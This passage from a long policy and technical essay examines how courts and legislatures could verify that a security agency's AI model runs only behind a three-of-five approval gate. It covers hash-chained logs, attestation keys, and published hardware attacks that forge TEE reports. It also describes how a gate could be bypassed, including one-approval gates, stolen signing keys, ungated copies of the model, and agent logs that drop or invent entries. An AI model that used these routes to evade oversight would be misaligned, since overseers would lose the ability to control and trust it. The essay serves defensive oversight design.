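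Proving that a receipt is in the log takes three hashes if the log holds eight receipts, and about twenty if it holds a million. A similar proof, of at most 21 hashes for a million receipts, shows that the agency has not changed or deleted anything since the overseer last saved a root hash. An official who has kept a copy of a receipt can demand proof that it is in the log.

A dishonest log keeper can still show one version to the court and another to the legislature. Laurie and colleagues leave the solution to others, but the court and the legislature could detect this by comparing their root hashes. The protection also covers only entries made before the logging system became dishonest, as Crosby and Wallach define their goal in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*.

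The newest receipts are the easiest to lose without anyone noticing, because the links between the remaining ones stay intact. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a remedy in which a system that decides whether AI agents may act stores each decision permanently before it answers, and refuses to answer if it cannot. Shaw tested it with 13 kinds of fault, such as crashes and full disks, over 70 runs and 155,946 requests. Every decision that reached a user was in the log. When Shaw let the database confirm entries before writing them to disk, crashes lost seven decisions across five runs, but every log still passed verification.

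The remedy limited each customer to about 58 decisions a second on a laptop, far more than five officials could approve. It also left log entries for decisions that never arrived or arrived too late. Shaw therefore cautions that such a log lists decisions, not actions, so an entry marked "released" doesn't prove that the model carried out the command.

### Commands that never reached the gate

Hashing a log cannot reveal a command that nobody logged. Zhao proves this by comparing two possible versions of the same month. In the first, the agency sends 40 restricted commands through the gate, each with three approvals. In the second, one more command also reaches the model by another route. The gate's log is identical in both cases, so examining it cannot show which one happened. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for AI agents, explicitly excludes completeness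 from its goals.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) show the same limit in practice in *Hearsay*, a study of the programs that run AI agents and record what the agents did. They made one such program leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. Its chain of hashes passed verification all 28 times. A different program, used as released, left tool requests out of its records in 19 of 28 runs. None of the 16 systems they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

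A second record, kept outside the program, did work. By comparing the two records in both directions, Dai and colleagues caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. For the agency, the second record could come from a telephone company, a drone's flight recorder, or network equipment that somebody else runs.

Such records make it much easier to disprove the agency's claim than to confirm it. If the gate's log is complete for the period, one surveillance order in the telephone company's files without three matching approvals shows that the gate failed or that someone bypassed it. To confirm that every restricted command had approval, the overseer would need outside records that would reveal any exception. A command sent to an ungated copy of the model might appear in neither the gate's log nor outside records, unless its effects reached someone who was keeping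 such records.

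## Who holds the keys

Almost every check described so far ends with a signature, and anyone who has the right private key can put a valid signature on a false statement. If the agency's director controls the key that signs the gate's reference values, the director can approve a gate with a threshold of 1. The server would report that gate accurately, the verifier would find a match, and the court would receive a passing result.

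### Seven keys and their holders

Most of the keys come in pairs, and only the private half lets its holder affect what other people believe. AMD publishes the public half of its root key, so a court, a committee, a journalist and the agency can all check the same attestation report without asking anyone's permission. The court's expert should get the public key from AMD, because if the agency supplies a file labeled as AMD's key, the court may be checking reports against a key that the agency made up.

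The table lists the keys that their holders must keep private.

| Key | Who normally holds it | What a dishonest holder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware maker's root key | The chipmaker | Certify a "device" that is really an ordinary computer, which can then sign any report |
| Device key | The chip itself | Sign false measurements, if someone extracts the key or the maker kept a copy |
| Code-signing key | The contractor that builds the gate | Sign a one-approval gate, which secure boot will start |
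| Key that signs reference values | The platform vendor or the customer, here the agency | Declare a one-approval gate to be the approved one |
| Weight-decryption key | The model's developer or a key-release service | Run the model on a machine without the gate |
| Officials' approval keys | Each official, on a smart card | Approve an unlawful command, which takes three of them |
| Verifier's result-signing key | Whoever operates the verifier | Certify that a server passed when it failed |

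The weight-decryption key has no public half, so every copy of it is dangerous.

Some of these abuses are easier to catch than others. A wrongly signed gate has a measurement that won't match correct reference values, so a dishonest contractor can do little with the code-signing key if those values are correct. A false result fools only people who never see the report behind it. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues give the result-signing key to the verifier's operator but leave the final decision to the relying party, and a court could also require the original report. Another expert could then repeat the check with public keys alone. A false reference value is harder to catch, because someone outside the agency has to build the gate from source to notice it. A forged device certificate is harder still, because the accompanying report looks genuine.

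### Who stands between the chip and the court

Spina and colleagues describe three paths by which a chip's report can reach the person who relies on it.

| Path | Whom the overseer has to trust | If the cloud provider is the agency's contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker only | The chipmaker | The contractor carries the report but cannot alter it |
| Cloud provider in between | The chipmaker and the cloud provider | The contractor could sign a pass for a server that failed |
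| Chipmaker's online service | The chipmaker, as a manufacturer and as the operator of a service | The contractor cannot forge the answer but could block access to the service |

If only the chipmaker is involved, the overseer's verifier receives the chip's own report and follows the certificates up to the maker's public root key. If a cloud provider sits in between, it does part of the checking and typically returns a signed statement that the hardware report was valid. The chipmaker's online service also returns a signed statement. A single server can use more than one path, for example if the processor's report comes directly and the GPU's comes through its maker's service. Spina and colleagues want operators to disclose which path each piece of evidence takes.

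Spina and colleagues decline to rank the paths, because a company that already depends on its cloud provider loses little by letting the provider check the hardware. For a court, however, the provider's statement is worth little more than the agency's own declaration, because the agency chose the provider, pays it and can end the contract. The strictest policy, which they call "provider-independent", accepts only evidence that depends on the chipmaker alone. They consider it typical for end users who did not choose the provider and for highly regulated work. A court that reviews a security agency fits both descriptions fairly well.

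This policy assumes that the chipmaker and the cloud provider are different companies. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) notes that this separation makes collusion less likely, but that cloud providers increasingly make their own chips. Amazon, for example, designs and operates the Nitro Enclaves used in two of the prototypes described earlier, and verifying their reports depends on Amazon's own root key. If Amazon were the agency's contractor, the "chipmaker only" path would still depend on the contractor.

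Apple had the same problem with Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple designed the chips, wrote the software and ran the data centers. Part of its answer was to add outside monitoring. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* says that several Apple teams cross-check each server before it gets the certificate that identifies it, and that an observer with no ties to Apple monitors the process. Apple also commissioned an independent audit of the controls over this provisioning system, covering May 2025 to April 2026 (Apple, 2026). The audit gives "reasonable assurance", an auditing term for a high level of confidence short of certainty. In 2026 the service also began to use Google's data centers, in collaboration with Google and NVIDIA, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. Both companies have their own reputations to protect, but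 users now have to trust them as well as Apple.

An overseer could borrow the idea of an observer at fairly low cost. When the agency installs the gate's server, an expert watches, writes down the chip's serial number and public key, and takes the list away. From then on the verifier accepts reports only from chips on the list. A certificate for an invented chip would fail this check even if the chipmaker had signed it. (A maker that had kept a copy of the real chip's key could still forge its reports.)

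### Leaving the keys with the executive

Under any arrangement, the chipmaker keeps its root key, the device key stays in the chip, and the five officials keep their cards. The remaining choice is who holds the keys for code signing, reference values, weight decryption and results.

The executive could hold all the keys. The agency could then fix a security hole at any hour without calling anyone, no outsider would need to see classified settings, and responsibility for any failure would be clear. It would also stop a rogue administrator who had none of the keys. This is a sensible choice for an agency that worries mainly about foreign hackers and its own junior staff.

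It does very little to restrain the agency's leaders. A director who wants a threshold of 1 need only order a few subordinates to sign, and every report will match. Honest leaders can also sign something false, as the NSA did for years with its descriptions of the alert list. Giving one key to the agency's inspector general would help, but only as long as the inspector general can refuse an order without losing the job.

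### A legislative office that signs the reference values

Suppose a technical office of the legislature builds the gate from source, checks it against the statute and signs its hash. The agency can still install any gate it likes, but the hash of an unapproved gate won't match the signed one. The legislature wrote the 3-of-5 rule, so its staff are well placed to judge whether a program follows it.

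In the United States, the legal position depends heavily on what happens after a mismatch. The office's signature is a form of oversight if the office only informs Congress, but if the server cannot decrypt the model without that signature, the office can switch off an executive weapons system. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one house of Congress overturn an executive decision on its own. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), it ruled that Congress cannot give executive power to an official whom Congress can remove, in that case the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit agency. That agency is the most obvious candidate to sign reference values. Requiring a legislative signature is therefore much safer legally if a mismatch only leads to a report to Congress than if it prevents the model from running.

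The agency's best practical objection is that the office's staff would have to read the list of restricted commands and other classified settings, and any of them could leak this information. The executive also decides who gets a security clearance, so it could stall the office by clearing nobody. Partisanship is another risk, since a majority loyal to the president might approve anything and a hostile one might hold up routine updates to win concessions elsewhere. Nonpartisan staff and a duty to explain each refusal would reduce both of these partisan risks but not eliminate them.

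### Joint signatures and deadlock

The agency, the legislative office and a court-appointed expert could each hold a signing key. The verifier would accept a reference value only if it carried enough valid signatures, much as the gate counts smart cards. There is some precedent for giving a court this role, since the surveillance court in 2009 banned new automated search processes without its consent. A signing key would add a technical check to such an order, because software without the court's signature would fail verification.

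Joint signing makes it harder for one branch to approve a bad gate, but it can also delay a good patch. Suppose, for illustration, that each office has a 90 percent chance of signing an urgent patch within a day, and that the offices act independently.

| Signatures required | Chance that the patch is approved within a day | Who could approve a bad gate |
|---|---|---|
| Agency alone | 90% | The agency |
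| Agency and either of the others | 89.1% | The agency with one other office |
| Any two of the three | 97.2% | Any two offices |
| All three | 72.9% | Only all three together |

Requiring approval from the agency and one other office adds an outside check and barely slows approval. Letting any two of the three offices approve is faster, but the legislature and the court could then approve a gate that the agency believes is broken. Requiring unanimity protects best against a bad gate but would delay more than a quarter of urgent patches. In a constitutional crisis the offices would not act independently, so real delays could be much worse than these figures.

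The law also has to specify what happens in a deadlock. If the last approved version stays valid, the old 3-of-5 gate keeps running during a dispute, which is usually tolerable. If approvals expire, as WhatsApp's do after three weeks, any office with a veto can shut the system down by doing nothing.

The old version may have a known security hole, however, so the agency will want an emergency exception like the one the surveillance court gave the NSA in March 2009 for imminent threats to life. A similar rule could let the agency approve a patch by itself for 72 hours, provided it puts the patch's hash in the release log and gives the source code to the other offices. This would make abuse easy to prove later but wouldn't prevent it, because a malicious patch could ignore the approval threshold, and 72 hours is plenty of time for an unlawful strike.

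### An independent verifier

Someone has to check the server's reports and sign the results, no matter who approves the gate. A university laboratory, an audit firm or a commission whose members serve fixed terms could do this for both the court and the legislature. Any of these would probably have more expertise than the court or the legislature, and less reason to want a particular answer.

An independent body still depends on whoever appoints and pays it, and its staff may need clearances from the executive. If it is the only verifier, anyone who wants to corrupt the verification has only one body to bribe, hack or secretly order to comply.

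Checking a report takes only public keys and the reference values, so more than one verifier can do it. The server could send its reports to separate verifiers for the court, the legislature and the inspector general. They could not deadlock, because none of them could stop the others from checking, and a false result from one would stand out against the others' results. Using several verifiers adds little risk to secrecy if the reports contain hashes and not the settings themselves.

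The weight-decryption key is harder to assign. The model's developer already has the weights, so letting it hold the key creates no new risk of a leak. But that would let a private company cut off a security agency in the middle of an operation, which few governments would accept. Giving the key to an outside office would raise the same constitutional problem as a blocking signature.

For the 3-of-5 gate, the most workable division is probably to have the agency and one outside office sign the reference values together, and to have at least two verifiers that answer to different branches of government. A service could hold the weight-decryption key and release it automatically for any gate with both signatures, so that no official decides case by case.

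### When a government orders a company to sign

A determined executive could bypass all these offices and pressure the chipmaker. In 2016 a US magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would weaken the passcode protection on an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino shooters. The phone would run such software only if Apple signed it. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case after someone else got into the phone, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful. In 2013 the email company Lavabit gave up its private keys under a court order that its owner could not reveal to customers, and he shut the service down.

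A government could order a chipmaker to certify a fake device, or to sign firmware that reports false measurements under an approved version number. The Trusted Computing Group considers a related case where a state forces a cloud provider to install compromised software. It concludes that hashes alone give customers no meaningful protection, and recommends audits and a public log of releases. Chipmakers could log their firmware and device certificates too. Overseers could then see a forced signature if it was logged, and it would fail the check if it wasn't.

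Requiring every restricted command to pass through two gates, one on an AMD server and one on an Intel server, would also help, because a government would then have to compel both companies. Both are American, though, so the US government could order both. A legislature could ban such orders or require the executive to report them to an oversight committee. Governments outside the US face a different risk, which is that the US government might be able to forge evidence about their own AI systems.

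Compelled signing is probably not the most urgent risk. It involves lawyers, engineers and managers at a company that has a lot to lose, and an executive branch that controls the reference values doesn't need it.

### OpenTitan and Caliptra

Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem with TEEs is that the hardware is hard to audit. Two projects address part of this problem by publishing the design of a root of trust, the small circuit that protects the device's identity and starts the chain of measurements. OpenTitan, whose partners include Google and the nonprofit lowRISC, is a design for a security chip. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started, is a block that companies build into larger processors. Anyone can read these designs and look for a hidden command that would make the chip sign a false measurement.

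An open design does not change who holds the root key or prove that a particular chip matches the published design. Reviewers can rebuild software and compare hashes, but they cannot do the same with a chip. Caliptra can check two signatures on its own firmware, one from the maker and one from the machine's owner, so a maker ordered to sign malicious firmware could not install it without the owner's signature. In the gate's case the owner is the agency, so this check would help only if an overseer held the second key.

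### A classified network with no outside connection

An agency like this one would probably keep its server on a network with no internet connection. A verifier on that network can't contact the chipmaker's online service, but it can check a report against the chipmaker's root key if staff bring in each chip's certificate and the chipmaker's list of revoked certificates. AMD's device key depends on the chip's firmware version, so staff also need a new certificate after each firmware update. If they bring in the revocation list once a month, the verifier may keep trusting a revoked certificate for up to a month.

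The overseer also has to get a nonce in and a report out. If a courier delivers the nonce at nine in the morning and collects the report at five, the nonce shows that the report was made that day. But the agency has had eight hours to find or prepare a machine that produces the right report, whereas an online verifier can require a reply within seconds.

It is better to put the overseer's own verifier inside the network and have cleared staff run it. They would take out only a signed result, which the agency could first inspect for secrets. The agency should not keep the result-signing key overnight, so the staff could store it on a card and take it with them when they leave.

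### Lost and revoked keys

The gate still works if one or two of the five officials lose their smart cards, but it cannot release anything if three do. Replacing a card changes the settings file and therefore its measurement, so someone has to sign a new reference value. This gives the signers an unintended say over who the five officials are, since they could make a newly appointed general counsel wait months for a working card. Approving deputies and their cards in advance would avoid most of this problem.

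If an office loses the key it uses to sign reference values, it can't approve any more updates until the verifiers accept a new key. The office could guard against this by splitting a backup of the key into five pieces, any three of which can restore it, so that no one person holds a full spare.

Theft is worse than loss, because a thief can sign false statements and date them before the theft. Revoking the key stops verifiers from accepting new signatures, but they still can't tell from the signature alone whether a report with an earlier date is genuine. A report that the overseer logged before the theft is still credible, but one that first turns up afterwards with an earlier date should carry little weight.

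If the server needs a valid certificate to obtain its weight-decryption key, whoever can revoke the certificate can stop the model from starting again. The Trusted Computing Group warns that one bad attestation signal can cause hardware worth millions to be wrongly condemned, and a security agency might lose its system during a crisis. Revocation should therefore probably need two signatures as well, though one office could be allowed to suspend a key for a day while the others investigate.

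### Signatures that must stay credible for years

A court may examine a command long after the agency gave it, and an attestation report from 2027 is poor evidence in 2034 if people can forge its signature by then. Events in late 2026 made this a practical concern.

On November 30, Anthropic published attacks on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Outside cryptographers judged that the work did not threaten cryptography in use. On December 2, US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed other discoveries that affect some systems now in use, but the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). A British official confirmed that the privately disclosed work was new, valid and separate from the lattice research (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms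 new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, have always existed and do not affect the post-quantum standards (Anthropic, 2026).

The US standards agency, NIST (2026), issued its own statement on December 3. NIST said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing the results Anthropic reported, and told organizations to "aggressively accelerate" the switch to them, starting with high-risk and critical systems. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that the statement names no algorithms and does not seem to address the private disclosures. NIST also promised a faster timetable for retiring the older standards, less than two months after publishing its previous plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*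 (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026).

Experts disagree about which signatures are weak. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the NSA's guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves, which are very commonly used for signatures, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Valsorda thinks that a larger curve, P-384, and the older RSA method might do for now. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, replies that the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA, so the new guidance could list them again even if there is no new attack. That is a fair point about the wording, but Soghoian also notes that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that the 256-bit curve P-256 was broken in the cryptographers' sense, which can mean a weakness that falls well short of a practical attack.

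The answer matters for the gate because Intel has used P-256 to sign its TDX reports, while AMD has used P-384 for SEV-SNP. If Valsorda is right, someone with the new method and enough computing power could forge an Intel report without touching an Intel chip.

An overseer has further reason for concern because the executive knows the details and the overseer may not. British officials learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. A security agency could know that a signature can be forged while a judge still relies on it. A legislature that wants to depend on attestation should therefore require the executive to tell the verifiers, in secret if necessary, when an algorithm they use becomes unsafe.

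The chip's signature is the hardest part to replace. Spina and colleagues call it "hardware-locked" because the chipmaker chooses the algorithm and neither the agency nor the verifier can change it. They require post-quantum signatures for the parts the operator controls, such as the continuous stream of verdicts. The NSA warns that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*. An executive order from June 2026 sets a 2031 deadline for post-quantum signatures on the most important federal systems, according to Matishak and Martin. An agency that buys a server for the gate in 2027 should ask for a chip that can sign reports with ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard. The second generation of Caliptra includes circuits for ML-DSA.

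In the meantime an overseer can preserve the value of reports with older signatures by acting before forgery becomes practical:

1. The verifier checks each report on the day it arrives.
2. It hashes the report and signs the hash and the date with ML-DSA.
3. It adds the signed record to an append-only log, and the court keeps a copy of the log's root hash.

Someone who learns to forge the chip's signature in 2034 could produce a report that shows a different gate in 2027, but the log for 2027 would not contain its hash. This check relies on hashes, which remain in use under post-quantum standards. It can't show that a report is genuine if the report could already be forged when it arrived. The verifier also has to stop accepting every vulnerable root key because, as Valsorda observes, authentication is secure only once none remain.

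Protecting encrypted secrets against quantum computers is more urgent than protecting signatures, because logging can't protect a secret that has already been sent. When the key-release service sends the weight-decryption key to the gate's server, the message crosses a network that the agency controls. The agency could record it, wait until someone breaks the encryption, and then decrypt the weights and run the model without the gate. Spina and colleagues require a post-quantum method for sending such keys, and the service should use one from the first day.

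## When the government under oversight owns the hardware

Cloud customers who use attestation depend on two protections. The chip keeps the data center's software out of their program, and the data center keeps people who might physically tamper with the chip away from it. A security agency would probably run the gate in its own building, so the people guarding the chip would work for the same agency that the chip's reports are used to check.

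### What the chipmakers do not promise

AMD and Intel assume that the data center's software may be hostile, but their guarantees do not cover attacks by anyone who can open the server and attach equipment to it. An attestation report also does not show where the chip is. *Mind the Gap*, by the Ethereum software developer Flashbots, points out that a report from a major cloud provider's data center looks the same as one from a garage. Much of the work on this problem comes from blockchain companies, which often depend on servers run by strangers who could profit from cheating.

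The exclusion is reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, lists armed guards, biometric locks, constant surveillance and six layers of access control at Google's data centers. Several people would have to cooperate to tamper with a server there, and one of them might reveal it. The essay quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google, on why a cloud company would not take the risk: "one whistleblower destroys your multi-billion dollar business".

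A security agency has much less to fear from this because it has no customers to lose, its guards answer to its director, and the technicians who would do the work are already sworn to secrecy.

### Forged reports and the makers' responses

In October 2025 Chuang, Seto and colleagues disclosed *TEE.fail*. They used equipment costing under $1,000 to obtain signing keys from fully updated Intel machines, which let them sign false attestation reports. They also passed NVIDIA's GPU check with a report from a different computer.

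Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used software alone to extract the secret from which one generation of AMD processors derives its report-signing keys. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with Fabricked* describes another software-only attack on AMD servers that can forge reports.

| Processors | What researchers obtained | Maker's response |
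|---|---|---|
| Intel Xeon, 4th and 5th generation, and Xeon 6 | Keys for signing reports, with physical access | Outside the guarantee |
| AMD EPYC, Zen 5 generation | A program's signing key from inside a confidential virtual machine, with physical access | Outside the guarantee, no fix planned |
| AMD EPYC 7003 ("Milan") | The secret behind the report-signing keys, by software alone | No action needed |

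Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the attack on Intel's 5th-generation chips, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the other affected generations. Intel told the researchers that no update can repair the memory encryption in current chips, so these servers will stay vulnerable for as long as they are in use. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) is equally brief about AMD's chips. Chip makers can still fix problems they have not promised to fix. In December 2025, AMD released updates against a different attack that required physical access, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

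AMD responds that Shen and Qin's attack depends on an older one. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) states that the older attack has not worked on up-to-date firmware since 2021. That may satisfy a customer who trusts the cloud provider to install updates, but it does little to reassure an overseer. Shen and Qin's attack can forge a report for any firmware version, including the newest, so the verifier cannot tell from the report whether the agency has updated the server. The simplest policy is to refuse all reports from EPYC 7003 servers.

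With a stolen key, the agency could run a gate with a threshold of 1 and send the court a report that shows a threshold of 3. A key-release service would accept the same report and release the decryption key for the model's weights. The officials' approvals are safer because their private keys are on smart cards, not on the server.

### Registers of known machines

Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting reports only from particular processors known to be in secure places. An expert could compile a small register of such processors when the agency installs the server. Google now has a much larger, public register. According to Flashbots, anyone who receives a report from an Intel machine can look up the chip's identifier there to see whether the machine belongs to Google.

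The Proof of Cloud Alliance maintains a database that does not depend on one company's records, because human witnesses confirm which provider controls each machine. The Ritual engineer objects in the essay that checking every processor in person does not scale, and notes that the alliance had not yet deployed its planned automatic checks and continuous monitoring. Scale is hardly a problem for the gate, which might need one server and a spare. Two witnesses from different branches of government could check both in a morning.

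If the agency buys a second server, steals its key and signs false reports with that key, a verifier can reject them because the server is not on the register. The register does not help if the agency steals the listed server's key, because the forged reports would then carry the identity that the verifier expects.

### Data Center Execution Assurance

Proof of Cloud is also the general name for cryptographic evidence that a machine belongs to a known facility. Flashbots' version, Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), adds a second root of trust. The chipmaker vouches for the processor, and the data center's owner vouches for the server's TPM, the security chip that records what software the machine started.

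If the agency rented a whole server, the check would work roughly like this:

1. The server starts and its TPM records the firmware, the operating system underneath the virtual machines and the other host software.
2. The TPM creates a signing key that works only while those records match approved values. The data center's certificate shows that the TPM is one of its own.
3. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the TPM's public key in its own attestation report.
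4. The verifier sends fresh nonces, receives a report from the processor and another from the TPM, and checks that the hash matches and that measurements appearing in both reports agree.

An impostor who combined a processor in a garage with a TPM in a real data center would fail at step 4. The verifier can also set a short time limit for replies, because relaying messages between two places adds delay.

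DCEA also gives evidence about the hypervisor, which an ordinary report from a confidential virtual machine does not cover. This helps because a hostile hypervisor can sometimes learn secrets by watching how a protected program behaves. However, DCEA is also more complex. Flashbots has a prototype on Google Cloud with Intel processors, but AMD processors lack some of the registers it uses, and cloud providers may not want to give customers the necessary access to their TPMs.

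### Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements

Intel's alternative is simpler. In *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (2026), Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney define a signed statement that a machine with a particular identity number belongs to a named owner. The processor's attestation report contains the same number, so the verifier only has to compare the two numbers and check the signature. Intel has released free tools for creating and checking these statements. Unlike DCEA, the statements give no evidence about the hypervisor.

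An endorsement describes a machine at the time of signing. Bronk and colleagues provide no way to cancel a single endorsement, and the default lifetime in Intel's tool is five years. If someone removes the server from the building in the second year, it keeps its identity number and can still pass the check. In a workshop paper also called *Mind the Gap*, Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach warn that a dishonest data center operator could remove an endorsed machine this way. They see the same weakness in DCEA, because both methods rely on the operator's inventory.

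### Why the building's owner has to be someone else

If the agency adopts one of these methods and signs a statement that the gate's server is in its own secure facility, the statement helps protect against outsiders. A foreign intelligence service could not substitute a server in its own laboratory, and a contractor could not substitute one in order to keep the real server at its office.

The statement doesn't protect against tampering by the agency, because it places the chip in a building where the agency's technicians can reach it whenever the director allows. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach assume that the provider prevents physical attacks and issues honest certificates, but here the provider is the agency, which the court is checking.

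Part of Intel's design could help because it lets someone other than the server's owner sign the endorsement. Bronk and colleagues intended this for companies that hire someone else to set up their machines, but a legislature's technical office could also be the signer. Its inspectors would examine the server in the agency's building and sign an endorsement valid for 30 days, and the verifiers would accept endorsements only from that office. If the inspectors found a problem on day 3, they would need to cancel the endorsement. Bronk and colleagues suggest a separate certificate for each group of machines, so that revoking the certificate cancels every endorsement under it. If there is only one server, the office could give it its own certificate.

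Another remedy is to put the server in a building that the agency does not control, such as a commercial data center or a facility run by the courts. Tampering would then require help from people outside the agency. The drawback is that every additional organization hosting the system could leak what is on it. A government might also secretly compel a commercial host to cooperate. The Ritual engineer's essay cites national security letters, which are US demands for records that forbid the recipient to mention them. The government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. But these letters demand only records, and the essay's suggestion that one could force a chipmaker to disclose signing keys is speculative, as the essay acknowledges.

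### Seals, cameras and inspectors

If the server stays in the agency's building, the overseer needs its own evidence that nobody has tampered with the server. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem because they monitor equipment that belongs to the government they are checking. They use seals, cameras and visits, and an overseer could use all three.

Inspection timing is harder for a server than for a nuclear reactor. According to the Ritual engineer's essay, the *TEE.fail* attack takes about 15 minutes. Once an attacker has copied the key, they can return the server to normal and forge reports from another machine. An inspector who examined the server the next day might find nothing wrong. The overseer therefore has to know that nobody has had unsupervised access to the server since it received its current key.

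In Intel's design, a factory reset gives the machine a new identity number, so forged reports under the old number no longer match a current endorsement. Inspectors could start by watching the reset, then sign an endorsement for the new number and seal the server before they leave the room. These steps do not help if someone altered the hardware before it arrived, so the inspectors should pick the server at random from a supplier's stock.

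A seal shows whether someone has opened the case. Each seal should have a random pattern, such as glitter set in glue, which inspectors photograph and compare on later visits. Intelligence agencies are practiced at opening sealed things without leaving a mark, so a seal that would reveal an ordinary thief's tampering might not reveal theirs. Repairs also cause trouble. If a memory module fails overnight, the agency will want to replace it at once, but the overseer will want an inspector present. A sealed spare server would let the agency keep working until the inspector arrived.

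Cameras can cover the time between visits. The agency will object to a camera in a classified room, but the camera can point at the locked cage around the server and away from any screens, and the recordings can stay in the building for cleared inspectors to watch. The camera would still be under the agency's control, so someone could replay old footage or cut the power. Old footage would be harder to reuse if the camera's view included a display of changing random numbers chosen by the overseer. The overseer should count a gap in the footage as a failure, as with a missing attestation report, and a gap of 15 minutes is long enough to matter.

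Surprise visits are unlikely to catch a short attack in progress. An inspector who arrives at one random moment each week has about a 1 in 670 chance of arriving during a particular 15-minute attack. Surprise visits are much better at finding lasting changes, such as a broken seal, an extra cable or an empty cage. Inspectors also need a legal right of immediate entry, because a guard who spends 20 minutes looking for an inspector's name on a list gives the technicians time to remove evidence.

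A resident inspector, who works in the building permanently, avoids most of these delays. The inspector could hold one of two keys to the cage, so that nobody from the agency could open it alone. Covering one post day and night takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time people, not counting leave. Inspectors who work alongside the agency's staff for years might also become reluctant to accuse them of anything, though regular rotation would help.

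None of this physically stops a government that no longer cares about getting caught. In December 2002, North Korea removed international inspectors' seals and disabled their cameras at its Yongbyon nuclear site, then expelled the inspectors. Other governments knew within days. An agency that threw out a legislature's inspectors would give a similar warning, provided the inspectors could report it without the agency's permission.

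Physical inspection also does nothing against attacks that use software alone, so an unbroken seal on an EPYC 7003 server would offer little reassurance. For newer processors, the overseer has to follow the research and be ready to reject a whole generation when someone breaks its security.

### A careless agency, a rogue administrator and a determined executive

How much a valid report is worth depends on who might want to deceive the overseer.

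A careless agency might restart the server with the training version of the gate, or forget to change the threshold back to 3 after an exercise. A valid report is very good evidence against such mistakes, because faking one takes a deliberate act such as stealing a signing key. Attacks on hardware therefore make almost no difference here, but the report can still mislead if the reviewers misunderstood the gate or left its settings out of the measurement. Many oversight failures are probably careless ones, like the NSA's broken filter and missing patch.

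If a rogue administrator tries to bypass the gate without the agency or the court finding out, the agency's guards and locks help the overseer. On a recent processor, the administrator would have to bring equipment into the building and spend time alone with the server, though software might be enough on an EPYC 7003. A valid report is strong evidence if the verifier rejects the EPYC 7003 generation and accepts only the registered server, and if the agency never lets anyone into the server room alone. The evidence is weaker if the administrator also repairs the hardware on the night shift.

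A determined executive controls the building, the guards and the repair staff, and can easily afford $1,000 of equipment. Without outside inspectors, a valid report from the executive's own building is not much better than a sworn declaration. Its one advantage is that nobody extracts a key and signs a false report by mistake, whereas the NSA's officials could say they had misunderstood their own system. The executive would need technicians who knew what they were doing, and any of them could refuse or later testify.

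Sealed hardware and inspectors from another branch of government make a forged attestation harder to produce and more likely to be discovered, but they cannot make forgery impossible. An executive willing to forge an attestation may not need to if the agency can run another copy of the model without the gate.

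## Other copies of the model running without the gate

An attestation report describes only one machine, because a chip has no information about what other chips are doing. If the agency sends valid reports from 40 servers, the overseer knows that those 40 run the gate but learns nothing about any other server the agency may have. No number of reports can show that every machine runs the gate unless the overseer has some other reason to believe that the list of machines is complete.

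Gloria Z, who wrote about TEEs during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), separates three questions about a data center owner's declaration: whether it is accurate, whether the work follows the rules, and whether anything is missing. Attestation helps mainly with the first two. Gloria Z lists the third among the problems with "no settled design".

An agency could send honest reports about the 3-of-5 gate and still run a model without it in four ways.

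| Where the ungated model runs | Why the gate's report stays valid | Most direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
| In a second virtual machine on the same chip | The report covers one virtual machine | A report on everything the chip runs |
| On an unlisted machine | The verifier never contacts that machine | A complete inventory |
| Elsewhere, from a retained copy of the weights | Copying a file leaves the original unchanged | Weights encrypted from the start |
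| Anywhere, as a different model that is good enough | The report identifies only the model behind the gate | Checks by the systems that receive commands |

The hypervisor that started the gate's virtual machine can also start a second one that runs the model without the gate. TEEs isolate virtual machines from one another, so the gate cannot detect the second one.

### Cloned TEE programs

In a related attack, the owner of a machine runs several copies of the same protected program. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) examined 72 applications designed for SGX, Intel's older kind of TEE, and found 14 that were vulnerable. SGX does not limit the number of copies, and Intel acknowledges that nothing distinguishes copies of the same program on the same machine. A password manager that allows ten guesses an hour would allow ten for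 each copy. Eleven of the 14 had no protection against this kind of attack. The other three used a counter that stops the owner from restoring old data but not from running two copies.

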